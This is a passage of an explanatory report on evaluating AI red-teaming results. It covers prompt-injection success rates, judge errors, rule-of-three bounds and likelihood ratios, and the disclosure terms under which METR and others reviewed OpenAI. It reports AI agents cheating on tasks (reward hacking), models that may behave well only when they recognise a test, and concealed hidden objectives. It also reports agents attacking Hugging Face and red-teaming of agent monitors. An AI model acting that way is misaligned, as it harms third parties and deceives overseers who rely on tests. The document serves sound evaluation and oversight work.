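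Published results for an Anthropic model show the same thing on a smaller scale. VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card, reports that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rate would have passed 78% after eight attempts, but it was 78.6% after 200. This is probably because some situations were much harder to exploit than others, or because later attempts were too similar to earlier ones. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

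A commissioner should therefore measure the success rate at several numbers of tries instead of calculating one rate from another. The number that matters depends on the rest of the governed system. If the airline suspends an account after five suspicious messages, a customer with one account gets about five tries. A fraudster with 100 accounts gets about 500, unless the airline notices that the accounts belong together.

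### When the judge is wrong

Even with matching quantities, the count is only as good as the judge. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real breaks that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as breaks. On average, the published rate will then be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

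Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems. Half of all attacks succeed on each, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rate is 46% on one and 60% on the other. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real breaks on the first system and counts 16% of failed attacks as breaks, while on the second it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%. An organiser would probably publish the judge's overall accuracy of 80%, which doesn't show this difference.

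In practice, judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two kinds of automatic judge frequently mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for harmful behaviour. Another study found that AI judges prefer text generated by the model they run on. Using the same judge for every system therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

False positives distort the measured break rate most when a system is hard to break. Suppose that only 0.5% of attacks on the airline's agent succeed, and that the judge recognises 90% of breaks but wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as breaks. The published rate would be about 1.4%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the counted breaks would be mistakes. A ranking of several well-defended agents could easily reflect the judge's errors rather than differences in how often the agents were broken.

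The organisers can correct for this if they have people check a sample of verdicts for each system separately. Rearranging the formula gives

α = (published rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems above. The sample has to include attacks that the judge rejected, because checking only the accepted ones would never reveal a missed break.

### What a written policy settles

Judges make fewer mistakes when they have a precise rule to apply. A program can enforce a rule as precise as "Never show anyone another passenger's booking" by comparing each booking the agent displays with the logged-in account. Dziemian and colleagues used this kind of check in most of their scenarios, with a program that searched the agent's record for the exact forbidden action.

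Judging whether the agent had hidden the action from the user was harder. A language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on each of up to three criteria, and the attack passed if every score was above 7. The organisers chose this threshold from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

The second requirement changed the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other criteria in 24% of the cases where it carried out the action, so its rate of 0.5% implies that it did so in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude with the second requirement and about eight times as vulnerable without it. The airline would want the figures without it, because a leaked booking harms the passenger just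 as much if the agent admits the leak.

A usage policy helps define what counts as a break only if the test follows that policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one clearly would violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but many of those successes may have been answers that the policy allowed.

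Some policies, such as those on stereotypes and hate speech, can't be precise because people disagree about the harm itself. Annotators in Singapore's challenge may have rejected flagged replies as much because views of bias differ as because the flagging was careless. A rule against "harmful content" is even less precise, since two judges can apply it conscientiously and reach opposite verdicts.

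The airline has a milder version of the problem. Its agent may not promise a refund that the fare conditions rule out, but it is unclear whether telling a customer "You should be eligible" counts as a promise. The airline can decide this before the contest. If it decides afterwards, it will know how each choice affects the published rate. The airline would also be sensible to report the leaks, which a program can count, separately from results that depend on someone's judgment.

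### Reading the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, and says it pays for these public tests itself. In its announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says the benchmarks and its automated testing make "rigorous, consistent comparisons" of models possible. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers using indirect prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these as 15 different attacks.

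Both figures come from the same benchmark with the same number of attacks allowed, so they estimate the same quantity for each model. The gap is far too large for ordinary judging errors to explain. It is reasonable to conclude that Nemotron is much easier to hijack than Argon with attacks like these.

It would be a mistake to add that Nemotron is 41 times as vulnerable. That ratio depends on the choice of 15. If every attack on a model had the same independent chance of success, the two results would imply these rates:

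| Number of attacks | Gemini 4 Argon | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 17% | 112 |
| 15 | 2.3% | 94.3% | 41 |
| 1,000 | 79% | almost 100% | 1.3 |

On this assumption, Argon would offer little protection against an attacker with 1,000 tries. But the failures might instead come from a few situations in which Argon fails every time, and then the rate would stay near 2.3% however long the attacker continued. The result after 15 attacks doesn't show which is the case.

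The small differences between the top models mean much less. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 2.5%, just behind Argon. Gray Swan would need about 45,000 independent tests of each model for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to be statistically significant.

Other figures on the tracker use different units. GPT-6.2 Sol also has a rate of 2.3%, but this is its chance of a break within one attempt in the test of safeguards against chemical misuse. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. Sol's rate can be compared with those of GPT-6.2 Astra (1.4%) and Gemini 4 Neon (5.7%) on the same test, but none of the three can be compared with Argon's result for prompt injection. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives prices per jailbreak, which are another unit.

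The benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, involves no attacker. It measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Astra's rate is 0.8%, while iAfrica reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Like a rate per try, this average doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. An agent that always cheats in five scenarios and never in the other 20 gets 20%, the same as one that cheats a fifth of the time in all of them.

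Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and collects attacks through its contests. After the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, it gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models. A developer could train a new model to resist similar attacks, which would improve the model's results on the tracker and perhaps its real security. It is less certain how well the model would resist a new kind of attack. Dziemian and colleagues found that the choice of attacks can change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of successful attacks in their contest, but when they ran a fixed set of successful attacks on every model, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse than Gemini.

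Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a company that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. The tracker is well suited to checking this. If the airline's agent has to read attachments from strangers, the airline could sensibly rule out Nemotron on this evidence, unless it plans strong safeguards of its own. To choose between Argon and Carbon, it would have to run both with its own rules and reply filter and count how many bookings each one leaked.

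## What a break proves and what a clean result proves

A single properly checked break in the airline's contest proves that the agent can leak a booking. If the contest finds no breaks, the agent may still be able to leak one, but enough failed attacks can show that leaks are rare, and the airline can calculate how rare.

### What one break settles

A reported break proves nothing until someone rules out a mistake by the judge, because false positives can outnumber real breaks when few attacks succeed. The organisers can remove most false positives by rerunning each attack that was judged successful and having someone else compare the displayed booking with the database. Asking the same judge to reread the old transcript would help less, because the judge might repeat the mistake.

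Kaur expresses the strength of a reproduced break as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the whole procedure reports a break on a system that can't produce one. If ε is 0.1%, a reproduced break multiplies the odds that the system can fail in this way by about 1,000. A clean result barely changes those odds, because attackers would probably miss a very rare failure.

A break is much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed. One break in 520 independent attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate from about one in 20,000 to about one in 94. Repeating the winning attack 100 times won't narrow that range, because it measures how reliably that attack works, not how likely a new attacker is to think of it. The break also proves a weakness only in the configuration that contestants attacked. If the reply filter was off, the airline still has to check whether the filter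 would have stopped the leak.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of producing a break and that the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all fail is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

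The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell their example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer, was known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors gave a new agent to 167 patients and saw no reactions. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would have been a 78% chance of seeing no reactions among the 167 patients.

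Surgeons also had to be reminded in the 1990s that a clean result does not prove zero risk, after some claimed that no patient in their series of keyhole operations had died or suffered complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three for any series of more than 30 patients. If none of n patients has had a complication, the rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk at 3/n. For 30 patients, that is 10%, close to the 9.5% given by the exact formula.

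Using the 95% bound as a forecast can mislead. Winkler and his co-authors give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three puts the test's false positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and with that figure the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. But 0.023% was a deliberately high estimate, so it made the positive result look less trustworthy than it was. With the paper's best estimate, one in 14,000, the probability was 5.3%.

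An organiser could make the same mistake with a judge who has never wrongly reported a break in 1,000 checked cases. To be cautious, the organiser might assume an error rate of 0.3%, and then dismiss a genuine break as the judge's error.

### How far a clean result should move opinion

Someone who already has an opinion about the agent needs to know how much a clean result should change it. The likelihood ratio for *n* failed trials is

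Λ = [(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

- *q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that one trial produces a break if the system is unsafe.
- *q*<sub>0</sub> is the same probability if the system is acceptable.
- *n* is the number of independent trials, none of which produced a break.
- Λ is the factor by which to multiply the odds that the system is unsafe. The further it is below 1, the more reassuring the clean result.

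Kaur, who works in a security company's research lab, applies this formula to red-teaming in a single-author preprint. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the harm rates are assumptions. She usually assumes that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one, because safety reports often claim improvements of that size.

The effect of a clean result on 520 test prompts, the number in the AdvBench set, depends heavily on the failure rates being compared. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 0.07. Someone who thought the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should then lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

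Kaur calculates how many prompts various claims need:

| True failure rate of an unsafe system | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Clean prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of "unsafe" tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

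When a failure is ten times rarer, the test has to be ten times larger. AdvBench is large enough for failures that happen once in a hundred prompts but far too small for those that happen once in ten thousand. Kaur considers 100,000 prompts a plausible limit on what anyone would run. At that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. She doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, but where one might be, she wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests.

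The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a system is unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, should require a Λ of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean prompts if an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time.

### When a clean sheet outweighs a break

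Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single break. With 520 prompts, this happens when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. Her claim is correct but easy to misread.

If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts, it should fail about five times in 520, and an acceptable system two or three times. No failures would be about 14 times as probable with the acceptable system as with the unsafe one. A single failure would still be almost seven times as probable with the acceptable system, because it is fewer than either system would be expected to produce. The clean result is stronger evidence, but both results favour the acceptable system.

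One break and a clean result point to different conclusions only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. Between 0.13% and 0.27%, a clean result is stronger evidence for safety than one break is against it, and below 0.13% the break is the stronger evidence. At 0.1%, one break makes the unsafe system 1.5 times as likely as before, while a clean result favours the acceptable system by a factor of 1.3.

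All of this assumes that an acceptable system can sometimes fail. That may be reasonable for rude replies, but the airline's rule is never to show anyone another passenger's booking. If "acceptable" means that the agent can't leak a booking at all, *q*<sub>0</sub> is zero, and one genuine break shows that the agent is unacceptable, however many attacks failed. The airline has to decide which standard applies before it can say whether one break in 520 is good news.

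### Attackers who break everything

A high attack success rate might seem to make a clean result more impressive, because the attackers were obviously good. But the formula depends on both *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub>. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and also 90% of acceptable ones, Λ is 1, and a failed campaign is no evidence about which kind of system the team attacked. Perhaps the team had a bad day. Kaur's illustrative figures show how much the difference between the two rates matters:

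| Procedure, with no breaks found | *q*<sub>1</sub> | *q*<sub>0</sub> | How strongly the result favours "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 to 1 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |

One campaign by a team whose results distinguish good systems from bad gives more evidence than five by a team that breaks almost everything. At the rates in the top row, it gives as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts. Kaur's argument therefore supports using skilled attackers rather than larger sets of prompts, provided someone has measured the attackers' ability.

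A positive control provides part of that measurement, because the share of the team's campaigns that break the control is an estimate of *q*<sub>1</sub>. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their testers break them.

A control can also show that the test itself isn't working. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own software for testing whether safety benchmarks measure what they should. The software was supposed to alter the format of each question and record how the model's answer changed. For one type of alteration on two benchmarks, the scoring program sent the model the original question 100% of the time. A check on a different part of the software had put the failure rate at 0.2% and 1.8%. While fixing the problem, they introduced another error that made some measured effects exactly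 zero. The study covered only two small models and five benchmarks and did not involve red-teaming, but a red-teaming contest could go wrong in the same way. If a faulty connection strips the attacks out of the messages before the agent sees them, the organisers will report a perfect score. They could detect the fault if attacks that should break the control also failed.

The control has to be about as hard to break as the failure that worries the commissioner. If the airline removes every rule from a copy of its agent, almost anyone will get it to reveal a booking, and *q*<sub>1</sub> will be close to 100%. That is weak evidence that the team would find a leak that occurs only when two passengers share a surname. A few successes also give only a rough estimate of *q*<sub>1</sub>. A team that breaks a control in five campaigns out of five might still have a true success rate as low as 55%,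 at 95% confidence. At that rate, with *q*<sub>0</sub> at 10%, one failed campaign would favour "acceptable" by 2 to 1, not 9 to 1.

Estimating *q*<sub>0</sub> is even harder, as Kaur acknowledges, because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. She suggests using an upper limit for *q*<sub>0</sub>, which is cautious because it makes the clean result look weaker.

### Thirty campaigns against a payments agent

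Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers and forbids it to send money to a new account without an employee's approval. The company hires 30 attackers. Each starts from scratch, without seeing the others' work, and makes 100 attempts, building on earlier ones that seemed promising. None of them gets the agent to send an unapproved payment to a new account.

The company might be tempted to announce that 3,000 attempts failed and that the success rate is therefore below 0.1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur thinks that counting such attempts separately is the likeliest way for evaluators to misuse her formulas in their own favour. With 30 campaigns as the trials, the 95% bound is

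1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> = 9.5% per campaign

Even if the attempts had been independent, the company would have been wrong to present 0.1%, the chance for one attempt, as the chance for one attacker. An attacker with a 0.1% chance on each of 100 independent attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two bounds would agree. The 9.5% figure also holds when attempts within a campaign depend on each other, as long as the campaigns are independent.

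Suppose 1,000 attackers try every year, with the same skill, time and access as those the company hired. At the upper bound, about 95 would succeed. A reader who took each attacker's chance to be 0.1% would expect one success. To lower the bound to one success in 1,000 campaigns, the company would need 2,995 clean campaigns, about 100 times as many as it paid for.

The 95 successes are a limit, not a prediction. A prediction also depends on what the company believed beforehand, as Winkler and colleagues emphasise. If it initially considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, its average estimate after 30 clean campaigns would be one in 32, or about 31 successful attackers a year. If it instead started with even odds that such attackers could never break the agent, and spread the other half of its belief evenly over all the rates, it would expect about one a year. A commissioner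 who publishes a forecast should therefore state the starting belief, although the 9.5% bound doesn't need one.

The company could also ask how well the result distinguishes a safe agent from an unsafe one. Suppose it plants a flaw in a copy of the agent, and the attackers find it in 4 of 20 further campaigns. That puts *q*<sub>1</sub> at 20%. If the company assumes that *q*<sub>0</sub> is 1%, the 30 clean campaigns favour "acceptable" by about 600 to 1. But 4 successes in 20 are also compatible with a true rate of only 6%, which would reduce the ratio to about 4 to 1. The company would probably learn more here from further campaigns against the flawed copy than from further campaigns against the real agent.

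Kaur's reporting template has 22 entries, which she wants evaluators to complete for every type of harm and every model. For the payments agent, the main ones would look like this:

| Entry | Payments agent |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | An unapproved payment to a new account, caused by an outsider with ordinary access |
| Procedure and unit of trial | Adaptive attack by hand; one campaign of 100 attempts |
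| Independent trials and breaks | 30 and 0 |
| Correlation between trials | Not measured; attackers shared no information |
| Upper bound at 95% | 9.5% per campaign |
| Success rate against the control | 20% (4 of 20), plausibly 6% to 44% |
| Success rate against an acceptable system | 1%, assumed |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/600, or about 1/4 with the lowest plausible rate for the control |
| Similarity to real attacks | Not measured |
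| Claim supported | Comparable attackers succeed in no more than 9.5% of campaigns |

The full template also covers how well the result holds up when testers reword their requests or use new kinds of attack, and what size of failure the evaluators decided in advance to look for. Most developers should have much of this information already, but few publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that included exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.

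### If the trials aren't independent

The obvious objection to Kaur's calculations is that real trials are rarely independent. Test prompts often come in families that rephrase the same request, and a system that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur accepts this and uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153.

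The correction would also matter to the payments company if its 30 campaigns came from three firms, each running ten. At a correlation of 0.1 within each firm, they would count as about 16 independent campaigns, and the bound would rise from 9.5% to roughly 17%. If everyone at a firm had the same ideas, the company would have only three trials, with a bound of 63%. Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the original formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. Her main reply to the objection is that correlation always weakens a clean result, so it can only strengthen her warnings about small tests. That is true, but it also means that the tests she considers adequate at a 1% failure rate may be inadequate.

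Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how hard it can be for a reader to make this correction. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found that four led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many of them were harmful. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would want to know.

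A shared cause is more damaging than similar wording. According to the table of Kaur's figures, each failed campaign by the best team favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1, so five should favour it by 59,049 to 1. But if there is a 1% chance that an unsafe system recognises the whole exercise as a test and behaves perfectly throughout, the five failed campaigns favour "acceptable" by only 59 to 1. Even if acceptable systems never broke, the ratio could not exceed 100 to 1 however many campaigns failed, because an unsafe system would always have at least a 1% chance of passing them all. Since acceptable systems do break in 10% of these campaigns, further failed campaigns would lower the ratio. After 50 in a row, the record would favour "unsafe" by about 2 to 1, because a system that recognises tests would be the more likely explanation.

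Kaur makes a similar argument in general terms: if a model adopts one strategy for the whole test, everything the testers observe depends on that strategy, which limits how much they can learn from all their trials together.

Another objection is that clever testers don't have to wait for rare failures to turn up by chance. Kaur says her limits would be proved wrong by a method whose workload grows more slowly than 1/*p* as failures become rarer. She thinks the strategy argument makes such a method unlikely to help, but admits she hasn't proved it.

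Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a method of this kind in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Ordinary sampling can take about a million responses to estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Their program pauses the model partway through its responses, uses the model's internal signals to pick out those that seem to be heading towards the failure, and continues those more often. It gives each continuation a smaller weight to compensate, so the final estimate is still correct on average. The method was more efficient than ordinary sampling in their experiments, but that doesn't settle whether its advantage grows fast enough to overturn Kaur's limits. Contestants on a website couldn't use it, because it needs access to the model's internals. It also estimates the failure rate for a given prompt, so someone still has to choose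 the prompts.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that measures how probable the harmful output was for each query, even if it never appeared, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures among a much larger number of queries. Near misses therefore count as evidence, which they don't under the rule of three. But the forecaster has to assume that the test queries resemble future ones and that the most dangerous queries follow a predictable statistical pattern.

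### Claims that behaviour can't verify

Some claims may be impossible to verify by testing behaviour, even with perfectly independent trials. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, are most concerned with hidden objectives, goals that a model pursues but conceals. A model that hides such a goal whenever somebody tests it produces the same test record as a model that never had the goal. Red-teamers see only that record, so they can't tell the two models apart.

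*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. If two kinds of model produce every possible set of test results with the same probabilities, no rule for interpreting the results can distinguish them. In the formula above, this is the case where *q*<sub>1</sub> equals *q*<sub>0</sub>, so Λ is 1 for any number of trials. The proof doesn't show that any deployed model behaves like this, and Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests can find failures and establish bounds on behaviour under the conditions tested.

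Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for setting limits on bias and errors under specified conditions, but not for showing that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. A common objection is that aviation and medicine also manage with tests and structured safety arguments. They answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI fails, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet.

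Seth and Sankarapu's account of what governments demand is less convincing. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, but checked only four against the original text. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents. The need to prove that a model has no hidden objectives comes from Seth and Sankarapu's own view of what would make such a report meaningful. They acknowledge that many of these instruments may deliberately ask for a sound process rather than proof of a result.

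They disagree with Kaur less than their title suggests. Kaur holds that tests establish a definite set of claims that anyone can calculate, each about how often a stated procedure produces a stated failure. The payments company's 9.5% bound is such a claim, but "The agent has no hidden objectives" is not, unless somebody can say how often the procedure would expose a hidden objective.

That rate needn't be zero, because a model might not hide its goal perfectly. If an agent with a hidden objective revealed it in 5% of campaigns and an acceptable agent never appeared to have one, 60 independent clean campaigns would favour "acceptable" by about 22 to 1. Clean results can therefore be evidence about hidden objectives, but it is hard to find out whether the rate is 5% or zero. Researchers can run a positive control by planting a hidden objective in a model and seeing whether testers discover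 it, but a goal that arose during training might be much better hidden than a planted one.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. They propose that developers who already give outsiders early access should let them use three additional kinds of evidence:

- simple classifiers, called probes, that look for signs of a property in the model's internal activity;
- experiments that replace part of this activity to see which parts affect the model's behaviour;
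- comparisons of the model before and after safety training.

They cite one study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But they accept that these methods are immature, and that a probe might detect something that merely accompanies deception in the test. A clean result from a probe therefore needs a positive control too.

They also say they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by testing behaviour alone. They would also do so if, in trials with outside evaluators, the internal methods were no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing well-behaved models from sophisticated deceivers.

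## Who pays, who may publish and what is left out

A payments company with 30 clean campaigns can claim its 9.5% bound only if it would also have reported a break. That depends largely on its contract with the testers, which few readers see.

Suppose the airline hires a security firm, and the firm gets the agent to reveal a stranger's booking. If the contract makes everything the firm learns confidential, the firm can tell only the airline. If the firm may publish after a review, how much the public learns depends on whether the airline can cut only the details of the attack or also the conclusion. The airline could also have kept the leak out of the report by limiting the test to refunds.

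Payment can influence a testing firm even when its fee doesn't depend on the result, because the firm hopes for another contract next year. Unpaid testers may also hope to be invited back.

If the firm mentions no cuts, readers have some reason to think that nothing important is missing, but only if the firm was allowed to tell them that the airline had removed something. This condition is easy to overlook.

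### METR's three agreements with OpenAI

METR worked with OpenAI under three different sets of terms in 2026 and has been unusually open about those terms. It reported problems in all three cases: with a model's conduct in tests, with agents that attacked another company, and with the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR could publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on anything else. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

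The warning was appropriate. An informal understanding may work well while the findings are mild, but the company's written rights matter more if a finding threatens a launch, which is the case readers mostly want to know about.

METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that OpenAI set the dates they could examine and that the scope consisted of seven questions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms.

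OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report. METR put a similar statement at the top of its Frontier Risk Report. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to mark the paraphrases.

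OpenAI also gave feedback on other matters, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They admit that this pressure, which would not appear in any contract, affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire AAL-1 audit might cost about as much. METR used the credits to analyse transcripts, not to pay salaries, but a small nonprofit might find them hard to replace.

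In its account of the incident, OpenAI described the report as independent. Critics disagreed because OpenAI, the company under investigation, had limited the scope, could redact the text, and would decide whether to invite the investigators back. They also objected that the investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack.

The critics are right that this was not an audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense, since nobody could have forced OpenAI to show more than it chose to. They go too far if they mean that readers should treat the report like a press release, because OpenAI's employees did not write the conclusions and METR risked its reputation on the statement about redactions. But that statement can't cover evidence that OpenAI never showed, or questions beyond the seven agreed on. METR also does not vouch for OpenAI's own account, which the investigators did not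 see before publication and had no mandate to check.

METR has since asked for broader terms. It wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The remaining agreement combined deeper access with much less publication. From 21 July to 11 August, one METR employee and one Redwood employee examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two employees could read internal code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The pair wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

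The public received only a broad summary, on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood had agreed to this and given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. For now, readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important from the summary.

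| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Two versions of the model, and its written reasoning | More than 1,000 transcripts, on OpenAI's premises | Internal code, documents and staff |
| OpenAI's control over the text | Approval of the post | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction of sensitive information |
| What METR could tell readers about cuts | It described the terms and said that no conclusions had changed | Agreed descriptions, and a summary statement | Nothing independently |
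| What the public got | A post with METR's conclusions | A detailed report with some redactions | A broad summary of 61 pages |

A similar exercise at Anthropic suggests that companies may give deep access in return for confidentiality. METR (2026) sent Anthropic a 26-page report in March, and only some of METR's own staff received even a redacted version.

METR published its monitoring review last, but began the work eight days before its staff arrived to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so the order of publication doesn't show that OpenAI's terms became stricter during the year.

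### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work temporarily inside OpenAI. At least two of these assessors have more freedom to discuss redactions than METR and Redwood had in the monitoring review.

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, but not the removal of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

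Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check models for behaviour such as deception. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

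Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI says the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype it never intended to release. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public. The committee can act on a finding that management would prefer to ignore, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

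In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors. But he argues that the agreements fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### The report from CAMLIS 2024

Government agencies that commission red-teaming sometimes withhold results too. In October 2024, about 40 people spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning for information security, in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was the in-person part of the ARIA pilot that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama model, Synthesia's avatar generator, the AI platform Anote, and a security product from Robust Intelligence.

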